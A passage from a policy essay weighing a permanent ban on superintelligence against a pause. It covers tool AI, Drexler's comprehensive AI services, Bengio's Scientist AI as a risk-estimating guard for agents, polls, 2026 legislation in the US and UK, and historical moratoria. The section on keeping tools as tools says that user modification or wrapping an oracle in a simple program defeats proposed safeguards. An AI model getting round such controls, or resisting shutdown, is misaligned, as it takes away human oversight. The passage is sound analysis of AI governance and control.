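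The chapter also cites modelling by the economist Anton Korinek and his collaborators, in which wages rise while AI takes over parts of people's jobs but collapse once it can replace workers entirely. In theory, stopping before that point would raise productivity without the collapse in wages. The chapter still predicts that AI will displace many workers over a period of years, and it recommends some form of basic income.

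*Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), by the engineer Eric Drexler, would allow far more capable AI. In his model, called comprehensive AI services, many systems each perform a limited task, such as translating a text or driving a car, and other systems develop new services when people ask for them. If an engineer wanted a spacecraft, some systems would propose designs, independently built systems would look for faults, and people would choose among the designs. No single system would both rewrite itself and pursue goals in the world. Developers could also control what each system knows and restart it from a saved copy to limit what it remembers. Economic growth and medical cures would come from automating research and development, including research on AI.

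Together, these services would be superintelligent. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which summarizes Drexler's later articles, describes intelligence as "a resource, not an entity". Drexler's future therefore does not require a superintelligent agent, but it would contain superintelligence if the law counted all the services as one system.

### An AI without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and several colleagues, describes a system called Scientist AI. Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, then founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it. One part of the system would produce theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. The system would have no goals of its own and would not act. Scientists could develop new medicines by using it to find promising hypotheses and choose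 experiments.

Scientist AI could also guard other AI systems. Before an agent acted, it would estimate the risk by averaging over all its theories, weighted by how likely each one is:

P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(harm | action, theory) × P(theory | data).

Suppose one theory has a 90% chance of being right and predicts a 0.1% risk that an action will cause harm, a second has a 9% chance and predicts a 1% risk, and a third has a 1% chance and predicts an 80% risk. The total risk is then about 1%, ten times what the most likely theory predicts, and most of it comes from the least likely theory. A guard that blocked anything above 0.5% would stop the action. The calculation can't include a danger that none of the theories covers, and safety proofs based on a model of the world have the same weakness.

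Bengio and his colleagues hope Scientist AI could eventually help people work out how to build a safe superintelligence, so they don't rule one out. A very good Scientist AI might itself outperform people at most intellectual tasks without ever acting. A law that defined superintelligence by performance might forbid it, even though it is meant as the safe alternative.

### Defence and human control

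Vitalik Buterin (2025), who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, worries in *d/acc* that superintelligence could kill people or permanently take power away from them. He wants technology to keep accelerating, but above all where it helps people defend themselves. This "defensive acceleration" covers tougher infrastructure such as the Starlink satellite network, protection against disease, secure software, and ways to tell true information from false. Most of its medical benefits would come from preventing epidemics, through faster vaccine development and cleaner indoor air.

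Wiblin and Harris (2024) report in *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* that Buterin rejected slowing or pausing AI. By 2025 he had moved somewhat closer to the pessimists. He preferred to make people legally liable for harm, but if that proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's AI computing by 90% to 99% for a year or two. That would be an emergency pause, and his plan includes no lasting ban.

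*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has a much broader group of supporters. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, lists faith groups, labour unions, conservative media voices, and progressive organisations among those behind it. The declaration's 908 individual signatories include Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Bengio. It repeats the 2025 statement's two conditions for lifting a prohibition on superintelligence. It also rejects systems designed to copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown, or control weapons of mass destruction.

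The declaration promises "unprecedented health and prosperity" from controllable tools but doesn't explain how they would produce it. Much of the declaration is about protecting family life, children and human skills from AI, which matters to many people who have no strong view on extinction. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, added a statement calling work an essential part of human dignity.

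| Proposal | What it allows | What it forbids | Where growth and cures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | Systems strong in at most two of autonomy, generality and intelligence | Superintelligence and full AGI, unless people later decide otherwise | Human experts with better tools |
| Comprehensive AI services | Almost any limited service, even at a superhuman level | Nothing outright, but it makes self-modifying agents unnecessary | Automated research and development |
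| Scientist AI | Systems that explain and predict, and agents that they guard | Actions that carry too high a risk | Better hypotheses and experiments |
| Defensive acceleration | Most technology, with priority for defence | Nothing permanently | General technical progress, vaccines and clean air |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | Controllable tools under independent oversight | Superintelligence until its conditions are met, and some dangerous designs | Controllable tools, without details |

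### What narrow systems have delivered

AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts protein structures, is the best evidence that narrow AI can be enough. Biologists had worked out roughly 200,000 protein structures by experiment over about half a century. By 2022, DeepMind and a European research institute had published predictions for more than 200 million. Two of AlphaFold's developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

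A predicted structure is still a long way from a medicine. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein that its lung drug rentosertib targets and to design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20. The result is promising, but the trial was small and short. Developing a drug usually takes about ten years, and roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. A superintelligence might choose better candidates, but doctors would still need time to see how patients responded.

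Narrow AI tools permitted under a ban on superintelligence can also weaken that ban. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) gives the example of AlphaChip, a system with superhuman narrow ability that has helped design several generations of Google's AI chips and produces layouts in hours instead of weeks or months. Better chip design makes computing cheaper, including for anyone who wants to train a banned system.

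### What general models have delivered

In mathematics, general models have begun to overtake specialised ones. In 2024, two specialised systems from Google DeepMind together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In 2025, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five. That year, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve also used general models to write and improve programs, which ordinary software scored. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969.

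In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They include a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), the company warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Even a correct proof may be of little interest, so how much mathematicians use the manuscripts will be a better measure of their value than how many there are.

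Discoveries in biology are harder to credit to an AI. In September 2026, Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. But a Copenhagen research group told The New York Times that it had already studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). If the group is right, the case is evidence that a general model can help scientists, but weak evidence that it can replace them.

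### Which of these gains would a ban keep?

All of these results came from systems below superintelligence, so a ban on superintelligence alone would preserve them. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would still allow systems like AlphaFold and many drug-design tools, but it would stop companies from training successors to the general models. Banning precursor traits might also rule out the model behind the 722 manuscripts, because a system that can do that much mathematical research can probably speed up AI research.

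The larger loss would be the discoveries that more capable systems might have made. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He had in mind millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, which might well meet the legal definitions of superintelligence. *Keep The Future Human* answers that the world already has millions of talented people whom AI could help, and that "we may lose surprisingly little". Nobody has tested either claim. The mathematics results are some evidence against the second, because if general models keep overtaking specialised ones, people restricted to narrow tools will lose more each year.

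### Why tools turn into agents

The writer Gwern Branwen made the best-known technical objection to tool AI in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A tool recommends an action and waits for a person to take it, whereas an agent acts by itself, which is faster and cheaper. If an agent could finish a job of 1,000 small steps in an hour, having a person spend 30 seconds approving each step would add more than eight hours. A company that trusted its AI would be tempted to drop the approvals, and its competitors would then have to do the same.

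Branwen also argued that agents become more intelligent than tools because they can choose what to learn from and which calculations to make. For example, suppose a learner must find the lowest toxic dose out of 1,024. If it can choose which doses to test, it can halve the remaining range each time and finish in ten tests, whereas it needs about 680 on average if the doses arrive in random order. Few real problems offer savings this large, but developers who want only a better tool may still let it make decisions for this reason.

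Drexler disagrees about how useful such agents would be. He argues that people want services such as a design or a proof, and that a set of specialised systems can provide them without one powerful agent. But supervised services are less useful to buyers who want the AI to act without them, such as someone who wants software that earns money unsupervised, or an army that must react faster than its enemy. Language models have also weakened his case, since one model now does many jobs that he expected separate systems to do. Developers can easily turn such a model into an agent, and Aguirre notes that AI companies informally called 2025 the "year of the agent".

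Narrow systems could become general when combined. A company could connect a planner, a programmer, a chemist and a negotiator, each of them legal, and let the planner direct the others. *How and why to read Drexler on AI* suggests that coordinated small models might outcompete large ones on narrow tasks, which could make superintelligence safer but also bring it nearer. A law that applied to each component separately would miss the danger. Drexler sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and he expects somebody to build the unsafe ones "unless actively prevented".

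### Keeping tools as tools

Aguirre accepts that greatly increasing any one of his three properties tends to increase the others, and that a very capable general system may be easy to make autonomous. Keep The Future Human suggests training models to plan poorly, or building oracles that avoid answering questions about what to do. Neither safeguard is secure if users can modify the model. A user could also ask an oracle to predict the results of many possible actions and have a simple program carry out the best one.

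Larger systems would consist of parts that people could monitor and understand, none of them close to AGI. Companies normally find it easier to train one huge model, but limits on computation would make the modular approach more competitive. Developers could also try to prove mathematically that certain features, such as an off-switch, work, which is much less ambitious than proving that everything the system does is safe.

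Aguirre would use liability to change what companies want to build. The makers of a system strong in all three properties would have to pay for any harm it caused, even if they had been careful, and a victim could claim the whole amount from any company involved. A company that showed its system was narrow, weak or passive would face only the ordinary rules, under which a victim must prove fault. This would give companies a reason to keep a medical tool narrow, for example. Because no court could award damages after human extinction, he would also let judges halt dangerous work in advance. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), issued during the United Nations meetings that September, adds criminal liability for executives and a halt to recursive self-improvement.

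Even tools that never became agents could be dangerous. Nielsen argues that a deep understanding of nature helps people do harm as well as good, just as quantum mechanics led to both modern electronics and nuclear weapons. His example is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. Scientists who had been working towards them publicly stopped once they understood the danger. Without superintelligence, people would probably discover such things more slowly and have more time to react. They would still need defences like those Buterin wants, and strict rules for some narrow tools. Aguirre would regulate an expert virology system more tightly than other narrow AI, even if it only answered questions.

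### A plateau or an open-ended future?

People who fear stagnation can point to evidence that progress is taking more researchers. Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Growth has continued partly because the world has kept adding researchers. The United Nations expects the world's population to start shrinking in the 2080s, and the number of researchers may eventually shrink too.

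The economist Charles Jones worked out what would happen then in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). If g is the current growth rate from new ideas, η the yearly rate at which the number of researchers falls, and β a measure of how quickly ideas get harder to find, output per person eventually stops growing at

(1 + βg/η)^(1/β)

times its starting level. With β at 3, roughly what the evidence suggests, and both g and η at 1%, people would end up about 1.6 times as rich as when the decline began, and never get any richer.

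AI tools could change this result without being superintelligent. If they made every researcher ten times as productive but then stopped improving, the limit would rise to about 3.1 times the starting level, which is still a plateau. If they kept raising each researcher's output by 4% a year, total research effort would grow by 3% a year despite the falling number of researchers, and output per person could keep growing by about 1% a year. Growth might therefore continue indefinitely without superintelligence if the ban let narrow tools keep improving. A ban that also froze progress in chips and algorithms, as the draft by Scher and colleagues partly would, would make a plateau much more likely.

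Some people would not consider a plateau a failure. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1848 that an economy could stop growing while people continued to improve their culture, morals and ways of living. Bill McKibben argued in *Enough* (2003) that people in rich countries already had enough technology to live well, and that going much further, for example by engineering their children, could make their lives less meaningful. Billions of people are still poor by those countries' standards, but ordinary growth could make them much richer with technology that rich countries already have.

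Mill's answer will not satisfy people who hope to end ageing or settle other stars, and Bostrom would count permanent stagnation as an existential disaster. People might still reach some of those goals through centuries of ordinary research. They might also enhance their minds with genetic engineering or implants. Nielsen doubts that this would be safer, because more capable people would also be better at finding dangerous technologies, and whoever controlled the implants could perhaps change how others think.

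Aguirre would let humanity decide later to build more powerful and independent systems, once it had the science and institutions to do so safely. His future could therefore begin with tools and eventually include superintelligence, which a permanent ban would rule out.

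## Is a permanent ban harder to win than a pause?

The polls and political events of 2026 only partly support the idea that a permanent ban on superintelligence is harder to win than a pause. A ban sounds like a much bigger request, but most politicians who reject it also reject a pause, and a pause would cost AI companies more in its first year than a ban on superintelligence alone.

### What the polls measure

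The Future of Life Institute published the best-known poll alongside the 2025 statement. It reported that 64% of American adults thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted fast, unregulated development to continue. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, so its poll is worth comparing with others. YouGov asked Americans about a six-month pause soon after the 2023 open letter, and in a 2025 poll for ControlAI, it asked British adults about a ban. Two research organisations, Rethink Priorities and the Sentience Institute, also surveyed Americans in 2023.

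| Poll | Sample | Demand | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 American adults | A six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 69% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 American adults | A pause on some AI research | 51% |
| Sentience Institute, 2023 | American adults | Regulation that slows AI development | About 70% |
| Sentience Institute, 2023 | American adults | A ban on smarter-than-human AI | 63% |
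| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Proof of safety before release | 87% |
| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | A ban on smarter-than-human AI | 60% |
| Future of Life Institute, September and October 2025 | 2,000 American adults | No superhuman AI until proven safe, or ever | 64% |

The 64% includes people who would accept superhuman AI once it was proven safe and people who would never accept it. Both groups could support a conditional ban, but only the second wants a permanent one. Support for a permanent ban in that poll is therefore at most 64%, and could be far lower.

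The Sentience Institute's survey gives the fairest comparison, because the same organisation asked about slowing AI and about banning it. The ban was only about seven points less popular, a smaller gap than the 18 points between the two differently worded polls about a pause. But neither the Sentience Institute nor YouGov said how long the ban would last, so someone who wanted a 20-year ban could have answered yes. These polls are good evidence that a ban can be nearly as popular as a slowdown, but they don't show how many people would make it permanent.

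People can also support a policy in a poll without voting for it. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* cites an NBC News exit poll from November 2026 in which 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But much of that concern was local. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reports that American communities voted on roughly 45 measures about data centres and passed about 33 that restricted them, mainly because of electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. People who voted for those restrictions may have no opinion on superintelligence.

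### Congress and the president

Sanders announced his bill with Casar on 3 September 2026, and the two introduced it on 23 September. The Los Angeles Times said the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Sanders also wanted to influence the coming elections. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he said, as Wu (2026) reports in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*.

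Much narrower proposals failed too. In mid-September, the Republican senator John Kennedy tried to advance his AI Emergency Button Act, a bill for an AI "kill switch", by unanimous consent, but the Senate blocked it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A single senator can block a bill under that procedure, so the result doesn't show whether a majority opposed it.

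Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. On 4 November Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wrote that the party's first-day agenda should be a pause on advanced AI, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence. Casar reposted this with a "Yes!" Other Democrats want less. MeriTalk reports that Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, supports an independent agency with enforcement powers like the Food and Drug Administration's. The Sanders-Casar bill was still in committee after the election and will expire with the old Congress in January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

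President Trump is the larger obstacle. He wrote that he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", and in September he dismissed guardrails, posting that AI needs only a strong and smart president. If he vetoed a bill, Congress could override him only with two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats would need many Republican votes. A pause would face the same veto, so asking for a pause instead of a ban would gain little in Congress before Trump's term ends in January 2029, unless he changes his mind or a pause attracts far more Republicans.

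The small city of Bloomington, Indiana, came closer to passing a ban. In November 2026, its council voted 7-0 to ban artificial superintelligence, according to Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026). Dave Rollo, who wrote the ordinance, conceded that the city couldn't currently enforce it but hoped other cities would follow. Mayor Kerry Thomson announced she would veto it. She accepted that AI carries risks but asked how the city would find violations and objected that it might have to monitor private digital activity. The council could easily agree on the principle because the ordinance would have changed almost nothing in practice.

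### Parliament and the British government

Alex Sobel introduced the British bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech for a new law. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it and to seek an international agreement. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. It was still considering narrower national security measures, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

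The bill's second reading, when MPs first debate and vote on a bill's principles, was due on Friday 13 November. It was twelfth on the day's list (UK Parliament, 2026). MPs rarely reach a bill that far down, and one they don't reach can proceed only if nobody objects. They almost certainly did not debate this one. Davies (2026) described a debate on AI risks, opened six days later by the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake, as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI. After 13 November, the Commons had nine more days reserved for such bills, the last on 19 March 2027 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Without government support, the bill has little chance on any of them.

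The government's position has moved towards stronger controls. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that the world was near a "tipping point" at which AI might improve itself without human involvement. He cited a letter from the government's AI Security Institute, which found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants the group's members to sign a "Manchester Compact" that November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the compact's four aims as human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit, and mentions neither a ban nor a pause.

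Burnham's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has called himself "incredibly worried" about human extinction. But he argued that Britain could reduce the risks in the long term only by building its own AI, shaped by British values, according to LBC's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*. Persuading ministers that the danger is real may therefore not persuade them to stop AI development, since they can conclude that their own country should be in charge of it.

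A committee of MPs has proposed a regulator with legal powers to pause high-risk training and to delay or prohibit the release of a system, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. This proposal falls between the government's position and a ban. Such a regulator could order a pause for one company at a time, without Parliament having to decide whether anyone may ever build superintelligence.

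### China and the companies

Neither China nor any leading AI company has endorsed a permanent ban. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI will "always remain under human control". His statement is compatible with a treaty against uncontrollable systems, but also with building superintelligence and claiming to control it. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay on AI's dangers, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman warned that "fearmongering" and confrontation would disrupt the global governance of AI.

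Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to start a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, which is much less than an agreement to stop. Sanders thinks they could go further, and told the Associated Press that Ronald Reagan had managed to negotiate a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. But by then the United States and the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons and years of experience counting them, while nobody yet has a superintelligence to give up.

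The heads of three competing companies have called for slower progress. Amodei wants companies to "pace" improvements in AI so that safety research can catch up. The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed. In November Amodei proposed principles for legislation, including audits, independent evaluators and ways to manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. These proposals assume that companies will keep developing AI. A few employees at OpenAI and Google DeepMind went further and endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill.

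### What each demand would cost the companies

A permanent ban would take away every future profit from superintelligence, whereas a pause would only delay them. Investors value money less the longer they have to wait for it, which makes the difference smaller than it sounds. Suppose that superintelligence would bring in the same profit every year, and that investors discount future money by 10% a year. A delay of t years then destroys this share of its present value:

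1 − 1.1^(−t).

A one-year pause costs investors about 9% of the value of superintelligence, a 10-year pause 61% and a 20-year pause 85%. Companies are therefore likely to resist a permanent ban far more than a short pause, but only slightly more than a 20-year one. If campaigners want a pause lasting decades, offering an end date may not soften the industry's opposition much.

In the short run, the pause would hurt the leading companies more than a permanent ban on superintelligence alone, because only the pause would stop them from training their next models. A company that thought superintelligence was 30 years away might prefer the permanent ban.

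### A clear line or a smaller request

Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, argues that slowing down does nothing about the threat of extinction. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), he calls on governments to prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". If nobody can control a superintelligence, companies that build it slowly will cause the same disaster a few years later.

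Miotti's claim is right if safety research achieves nothing in the extra time. If research makes progress, a delay lowers the risk, as in Bostrom's model. Governments could also use the time to negotiate a ban. But companies might spend the extra years making their systems more capable, and a slowdown never requires them to stop. The claim is stronger against a slowdown than against a pause, because a pause at least halts the most dangerous work while it lasts.

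Supporters of a ban have other reasons to prefer it. "Nobody should build superintelligence" is easy to explain and to turn into a moral norm, while supporters of a pause have to argue about how long it should last and which compute thresholds to set. If lawmakers can define superintelligence narrowly, a ban leaves most AI alone, so a doctor who uses AI to read scans has no reason to oppose it. During a two-year pause, companies could also keep their researchers, buy chips and prepare to resume the day it ended. That would make little sense under a ban that investors expected to last.

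The case for a pause is that people can support it together even if they disagree about whether anyone will ever solve alignment. A legislator can also defend a pause as a precaution without claiming to know what will be true in 2126. If the pause goes well, its supporters can ask for an extension, and by then they will have inspectors and some experience enforcing it.

ControlAI's own campaign in Britain began with a smaller request. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that the group's staff, about three of whom lobbied British politicians directly, started with no contacts in Parliament. They first asked politicians to sign a statement that superintelligence threatens national security and that the most powerful AI needs binding regulation. By 2026, more than 125 parliamentarians had signed. ControlAI then backed an amendment that would let ministers shut down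 data centres in an emergency, which had the support of 11 MPs according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Sobel's bill and the letter from more than 70 politicians came only after that.

The fall from 125 to about 70 suggests that fewer politicians support a ban than support regulation. But the three numbers aren't strictly comparable, because ControlAI collected the first signatures over more than a year and had much less time for the letter, and because peers can't sign amendments in the Commons. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government rejected both the ban and the kill switch, which was a smaller request.

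Some campaigners hope that demanding a permanent ban will make a pause look moderate. The evidence for this is mixed. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two experiments in which 2,772 American adults read about moderate and radical groups in the animal rights and climate movements. The radical group increased support for the moderate one, but only when it used radical tactics, such as damaging property. Radical goals alone had no such effect. If the same is true of AI, demanding a permanent ban won't by itself increase support for a pause.

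Winning a pause could also weaken the demand for anything further. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The treaty ended most of the radioactive fallout that had frightened the public, and the protests faded. The superpowers went on testing underground for decades, and most of the nuclear tests in history took place after the treaty. An AI pause might likewise calm the public without stopping the race to build superintelligence.

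### Do pauses become permanent?

Whether campaigners can safely ask for a pause depends partly on what usually happens when a pause is due to end. The table compares six cases. The row on nuclear weapons covers the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was a fixed-term agreement rather than a pause, but its members faced the same decision when the term ran out.

| Halt or agreement | Intended length | What would end it | Outcome |
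|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests by three powers, 1958 | One year at first | Any of the three resuming | Soviet Union resumed in 1961 |
| Spread of nuclear weapons, 1970 | 25 years | Members had to choose a new term | Extended indefinitely in 1995 |
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | Until scientists met to discuss the risks | Agreement on safety rules | Ended after about seven months |
| Commercial whaling, 1986 | Review by 1990 | A three-quarters vote | Still in force |
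| US funding for gain-of-function research, 2014 | Until a new policy existed | The government adopting the policy | Ended in 2017 |
| Older German nuclear reactors, 2011 | Three months | Automatic expiry | Became a full phase-out |

The whaling moratorium began as a temporary halt and became indefinite, largely because of a voting rule. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7 to set commercial catches at zero from the 1985–86 season and promised to reconsider by 1990. Raising the limits again requires three-quarters of the votes. Scientists did much of what the moratorium's critics asked for, and in 1994 the commission accepted a scientific method for setting safe catches, but it has never used the method to allow commercial hunting.

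Countries that wanted to hunt whales found ways around the moratorium. Norway was not bound because it had objected, Iceland left the commission and rejoined with a reservation, and Japan left in 2019. Whale populations can recover while three countries hunt limited numbers, but a halt on superintelligence could fail because of a single country.

The terms of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also made it hard to let the treaty lapse. Members had to hold a conference after 25 years and choose, by majority, between extending it indefinitely and extending it for one or more fixed periods, with no option to end it immediately. Most members had no nuclear weapons and wanted their neighbours to stay without them too. To win over doubtful members, the conference also adopted disarmament goals, stronger reviews and a resolution on the Middle East.

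The two scientific pauses ended because their organisers meant them to. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues asked scientists to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February, and researchers who wanted to resume the work helped to write the rules. The participants agreed that most of the experiments could resume with safeguards matched to the risk, such as weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory.

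The gain-of-function pause covered federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread. It began in October 2014, after accidents at government laboratories, and at first affected 18 projects, some of which soon received exemptions. In December 2017 the government adopted a process for reviewing such research and lifted the pause. Trump ordered a new halt on funding for dangerous experiments in May 2025, so a government can reimpose a pause after lifting it, though a second pause on superintelligence might come too late.

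Germany's three-month halt would have expired automatically, but most German politicians already wanted to give up nuclear power. A 2002 law had set out a gradual phase-out, and Chancellor Angela Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives only months before the Fukushima accident. Two weeks after she announced the halt, her party lost power in the state of Baden-Württemberg to a coalition led by the Greens. In June 2011 the German parliament voted 513 to 79 for a complete phase-out. Germany could also buy electricity or generate it in other ways, and it lost no military advantage to countries that kept their reactors.

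The pause on nuclear tests failed because each of the three governments could end it alone, and each feared that the others were preparing to do so. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. In October the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb in history. Supporters of an AI pause worry most that it would fail for the same reason.

In these cases, a halt lasted when ending it required a large majority or when most people in power had already turned against the activity. It ended when the organisers had promised to lift it once rules existed, or when one rival could gain by resuming. Six well-known cases are only a rough guide, but AI resembles the cases where the halt ended more than those where it lasted, because many researchers want to continue and the United States and China are rivals.

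The wording of a pause matters for the same reason. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would work like the one on gain-of-function research, since it ends when a new department has its staff and rules. A president who favoured superintelligence could appoint people who would write weak rules quickly. A bill from the independent Australian MP Andrew Gee has a stronger design. It would pause new AI data centres until Parliament had created safeguards and expressly ended the moratorium, according to the Cowra Guardian's *AI boom faces regional reality check*. If legislators never voted to lift such a pause, it would last as long as an indefinite ban.

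Campaigners could therefore ask for a pause and write it to continue by default. But many companies and hostile legislators would fight that clause as hard as they would fight a ban.
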